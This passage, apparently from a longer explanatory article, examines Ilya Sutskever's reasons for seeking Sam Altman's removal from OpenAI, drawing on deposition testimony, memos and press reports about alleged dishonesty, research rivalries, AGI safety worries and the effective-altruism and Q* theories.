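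Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, as Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Altman called Sutskever a dear friend and one of the greatest minds of their generation. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. According to the memo, Pachocki was one of the researchers Altman had set against Sutskever.

In his farewell post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Taken literally, this is the closest he came to retracting what he had told the board. But people seldom attack an employer in a farewell message, and Vox reported days later that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose vested equity. OpenAI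 said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it dropped the terms. It is not publicly known whether Sutskever signed such papers. His sworn testimony is better evidence of what he thought of Altman than the farewell post.

Sutskever said in the deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that seemed to him better suited to a new company. He did not mention Altman or the firing. He announced the company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, and described its purpose to Molo as "a new and different kind of research". This may be the whole reason he left, though he would have had trouble pursuing that vision at OpenAI anyway after trying to remove its chief executive and then losing his board seat. By October 2025 he had not spoken to Altman for ten months or a year, or to Brockman for about 15 months.

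## Why Sutskever wanted Altman removed

Sutskever testified under oath that he wanted Altman removed because he believed Altman lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Others have proposed different motives. Journalists have reported that Sutskever did not trust Altman with AGI, and Satya Nadella suspected jealousy. Altman's allies blamed effective altruism, a movement in which many fear that AI could cause human extinction. In the week of the firing, people also talked about an alarming research result called Q*. The explanations based on effective altruism and Q* do not fit well with the testimony and the dates, but the others can all be partly true.

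### Lying and bad management

Altman's alleged lying is the best-supported motive, because Sutskever accused him of it in a memo before the firing and twice confirmed the accusation under oath. Much of the memo was hearsay from Murati, which weakens it as evidence against Altman. The hearsay matters less for Sutskever's motive, which depends only on whether he believed her, and he testified that he did.

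He also had some first-hand experience to go on. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises a 2025 account by Keach Hagey, the Wall Street Journal reporter whose article Eddy read from at the deposition. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of her article. McCauley has testified that the claim was false. Sutskever could compare it with what McCauley told him, without any screenshots from Murati. But Toner's article came out in October 2023, when he had been considering the removal for about a year, so the episode can only have confirmed an opinion he already held.

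At the trial, Sutskever also gave a more personal reason. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes him as saying that he felt "a great deal of ownership" over OpenAI and didn't want it destroyed, and presents this as part of why he took his concerns to the board. Ortutay and O'Brien connect this fear with his later decision to support Altman's return. One of the reports may have attached his answer to the wrong event, or he may have feared first that Altman was slowly ruining the company and then that firing him would ruin it within days.

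Sutskever's view of what OpenAI was building helps explain why he thought Altman's dishonesty called for dismissal. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who read the memos for The New Yorker, found no "smoking gun" in them, according to passages reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. They describe an accumulation of incidents, such as contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. A reader might overlook many of these individually, and plenty of chief executives have kept their jobs after worse.

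### The "finger on the button"

Before the firing, Sutskever told three board members that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to a 2025 Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao, excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. A year later, Farrow and Marantz reported nearly the same words, without "for AGI", but said he spoke to one board member. Neither report names its source for the remark. The most likely sources are the directors who heard it, so both reports may rely on the same person. In the unsealed parts of the deposition, nobody asks Sutskever whether he said it.

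Murati reportedly had the same worry. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, repeats Hao's report that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and her unnamed sources say Sutskever thought AGI was close. By the summer of 2023, he was spending half his time on safety, after years of working mostly on making AI more capable. He told new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker to protect its core scientists before releasing AGI. The same sources say he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound decisions about safety impossible.

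On this account, Sutskever's worry about AGI grew out of his complaint that Altman lied. If executives can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, they can't judge whether a system is safe to release, and researchers waste time on competing instructions. Sutskever made a similar connection in court, testifying that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal" and counting safe AGI among those goals, according to The Star.

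He probably did not invent that connection for the trial. Farrow and Marantz quote his conclusion that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The quotation appears in their passage about the memos, so it probably comes from one, though they don't say so explicitly. In one memo, he also worried about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear".

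Sutskever had doubted Altman's motives as early as September 2017, when he and Brockman sent Altman a message during negotiations over OpenAI's future structure. According to The Mendocino Voice, they wrote that they did not trust his judgments in the negotiations and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked about his political goals. Molo showed Altman the message at the trial, and Altman told the court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

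The message shouldn't carry too much weight, because both men went on to work under Altman for years. They had some protection in a private agreement, reported by Farrow and Marantz, under which Altman would become chief executive but resign if Sutskever and Brockman both thought it necessary. All three confirmed its existence, though Altman disputes their description of it, and Brockman calls it an informal offer from Altman. By 2023 the agreement was useless to Sutskever, who was writing a memo against Brockman as well. But it shows that he had long considered Altman's position conditional and himself one of the people entitled to judge it.

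In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, however, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for anyone who could be described as a saint to reach that position, but added, "I think it's worth trying."

If almost every candidate will be a politician, Altman's taste for power hardly sets him apart. But Sutskever began the remark with "Right now, my view is", two years after the firing had failed, and he may have expected better candidates in 2023. It is also unclear whether he had Altman in mind, because the unsealed pages don't include the question he was answering.

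His support for Altman's return is more direct evidence against this motive. One might expect someone who thought Altman should not control AGI to resist for longer than three days. But by Monday morning Altman had a job waiting at Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him there, so keeping him out of OpenAI would no longer have kept him away from AGI.

Sutskever may have had a more concrete grievance over safety. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under him and the researcher Jan Leike to work out how to control AI more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it got 1% or 2%. One researcher complained that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware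 for profitable work.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman since before the team existed. A broken promise on that scale would have given him good reason to be angry, but nothing in his published testimony connects it with the firing.

### Pachocki, Amodei and lost standing

Sutskever also complained in the memo about how Altman had treated him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research by November 2023, was becoming a rival for control of the company's research. Hagey reports that Altman promised both men they could set the direction of that research, which led to months of lost productivity, and that Sutskever began looking to replace Altman at that point.

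Sutskever summarised the episode in the memo: "Involves Sam lying, undermining Mira, undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya." Eddy asked what the lie was, and Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When she asked whether he had perceived that as lying, his lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment, and Eddy moved on without an answer.

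The memo and the testimony support Hagey's central claim that Altman told the two men incompatible things. They don't establish exactly what he promised or when. Hagey also claims that the dispute started Sutskever's search for a replacement. That is consistent with Sutskever's "at least a year" only if the trouble with Pachocki had begun by autumn 2022.

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at the company that October, and that Sutskever then appealed to members of the board. That order is doubtful. According to an extract from Hagey's account, reproduced by lennxa in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, Sutskever emailed Toner in late September asking to talk. On the phone the next day, he hesitated for some time before telling her, "You should talk to Mira more." If both reports have their dates right, he approached the board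 before Altman reduced his role, so the reduction can't have started his campaign. He may have seen it coming, however, and it could have made him more determined.

The memo's complaint involving Dario Amodei dates from before he left OpenAI in 2020. Under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", Sutskever wrote that Altman had not taken a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. When Eddy asked why he blamed Altman for what Amodei wanted, Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He didn't know exactly what they were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman "should've rejected them outright".

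This complaint was more about Altman's weakness than his dishonesty. Sutskever had a personal stake in it because he was one of the leaders of OpenAI's research, and Amodei's plan would have put someone else in charge of all of it. Nearly three years after Amodei left, Sutskever still thought the episode belonged in a case for firing Altman. His authority over research was also at stake with Pachocki.

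Nadella's suggestion of jealousy adds little to this. The American Bazaar quotes his testimony more fully, as "there must have been some jealousies or communications or what have you", while Windows Central quotes him as saying that there "may have been some jealousy coming through". He was guessing, because the directors would not tell him why they had acted, and he does not accuse Sutskever by name in either quotation.

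The published evidence can't rule out that Sutskever acted out of wounded pride and used concern about Altman's honesty as an excuse. Removing Altman could have restored Sutskever's influence over research, even though he did not take the top job himself. But he could have been both hurt and concerned about honesty. If Altman promised the same authority to two people, he misled at least one of them, and that person had reason both to resent it and to stop trusting him. The 2017 message makes pure rivalry less likely, since it shows Sutskever questioning Altman's judgment and motives years before Pachocki threatened his position.

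### The effective-altruism explanation

The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) described a theory linking it to tension over OpenAI's nonprofit origins and a wider split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers". Altman's allies soon made the theory more specific. Chris Lehane, a communications adviser who helped Altman that weekend, has insisted that rogue effective altruists organised a coup. Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, told Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness".

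The suspicion had some basis, since Toner had links to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, and Sutskever often talked about the dangers of AGI. But a shared worry about AI doesn't show that they conspired, and by his own account Sutskever was distant from the others. He had little contact with Toner or McCauley before that autumn. He disapproved of Toner's article, opposed the merger with Anthropic and did not share her view that OpenAI's destruction would fit its mission.

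Hao's sources also describe beliefs that are hard to reconcile with a plot to stop or destroy the company. One researcher said Sutskever was among those who think that building AGI "will bring about a rapture". People around him found him more excited and more afraid than ever. One of his complaints about Altman was that research was going too slowly.

In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi argues that the effective-altruist story is false and that the board fired Altman for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. He openly fears that AI could escape human control and has an interest in defending people who share that fear, but the testimony supports his account. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, also denied that week that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

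The theory doesn't explain Sutskever's motives, even if concern about AI influenced how Toner and McCauley understood their duties. It also conflicts with the AGI explanation less than it seems to. Sutskever could think Altman unfit to control AGI without belonging to any movement, and he said he wanted OpenAI to survive and build AGI.

### Q*

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve mathematical problems at grade-school level. Some researchers saw even this as a step towards machines that could reason.

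Elon Musk helped sustain the idea that Sutskever had acted out of fear. Fortune (2023) reported that week that Musk wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman, but Musk did not claim to know the answer.

None of the published testimony supports the theory. Sutskever does not mention Q* in the unsealed parts of his deposition, and it is not among the six incidents that McCauley agreed had played a part. Much of the deposition remains sealed, so this does not rule the theory out. The dates are stronger evidence against it. Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year and approached Toner in September, so a discovery in the weeks before the firing could at most have added urgency.

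Hao's account is also hard to reconcile with the idea that rapid progress frightened Sutskever into acting, since her sources say he was losing faith that OpenAI could keep up its technical progress. He could have had both worries, but Q* would then have eased one and added to the other.

### The independent directors' own reasons

Sutskever's motives explain only his own vote. He complained mostly about how Altman treated his executives, whereas Toner and McCauley had grievances about his treatment of the board. The "pattern of behavior" that Toner described in her testimony referred to Altman's honesty and candour as well as his resistance to the board's oversight.

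Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, drawing on Hagey's account, reports that in the summer of 2023 a director learned by chance that OpenAI's Startup Fund was apparently not paying out to its intended investors. The board found out only months later that Altman himself owned the fund. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Sutskever called Toner not long afterwards, so she already had a reason to distrust Altman before Sutskever told her his own reasons.

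Toner had also checked one of Altman's statements herself. He had described three GPT-4 enhancements as approved, but she found that the safety board had approved only one, according to Hagey. McCauley learned of the unreviewed test release in India when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it.

In a May 2024 interview, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said two executives had told the board about "psychological abuse" by Altman. She did not name them in the interview, but Sutskever and Murati are obvious candidates.

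When Molo confronted Altman at the trial with the directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was not aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony, KTVZ reports.

Toner and McCauley's grievances involved safety more concretely than anything Sutskever is publicly known to have experienced himself, but they mainly objected that Altman had withheld information or misinformed them, which made it impossible to supervise him. They read Sutskever's memos as confirmation of what they already believed, so they could vote with him without sharing his resentment over Pachocki.
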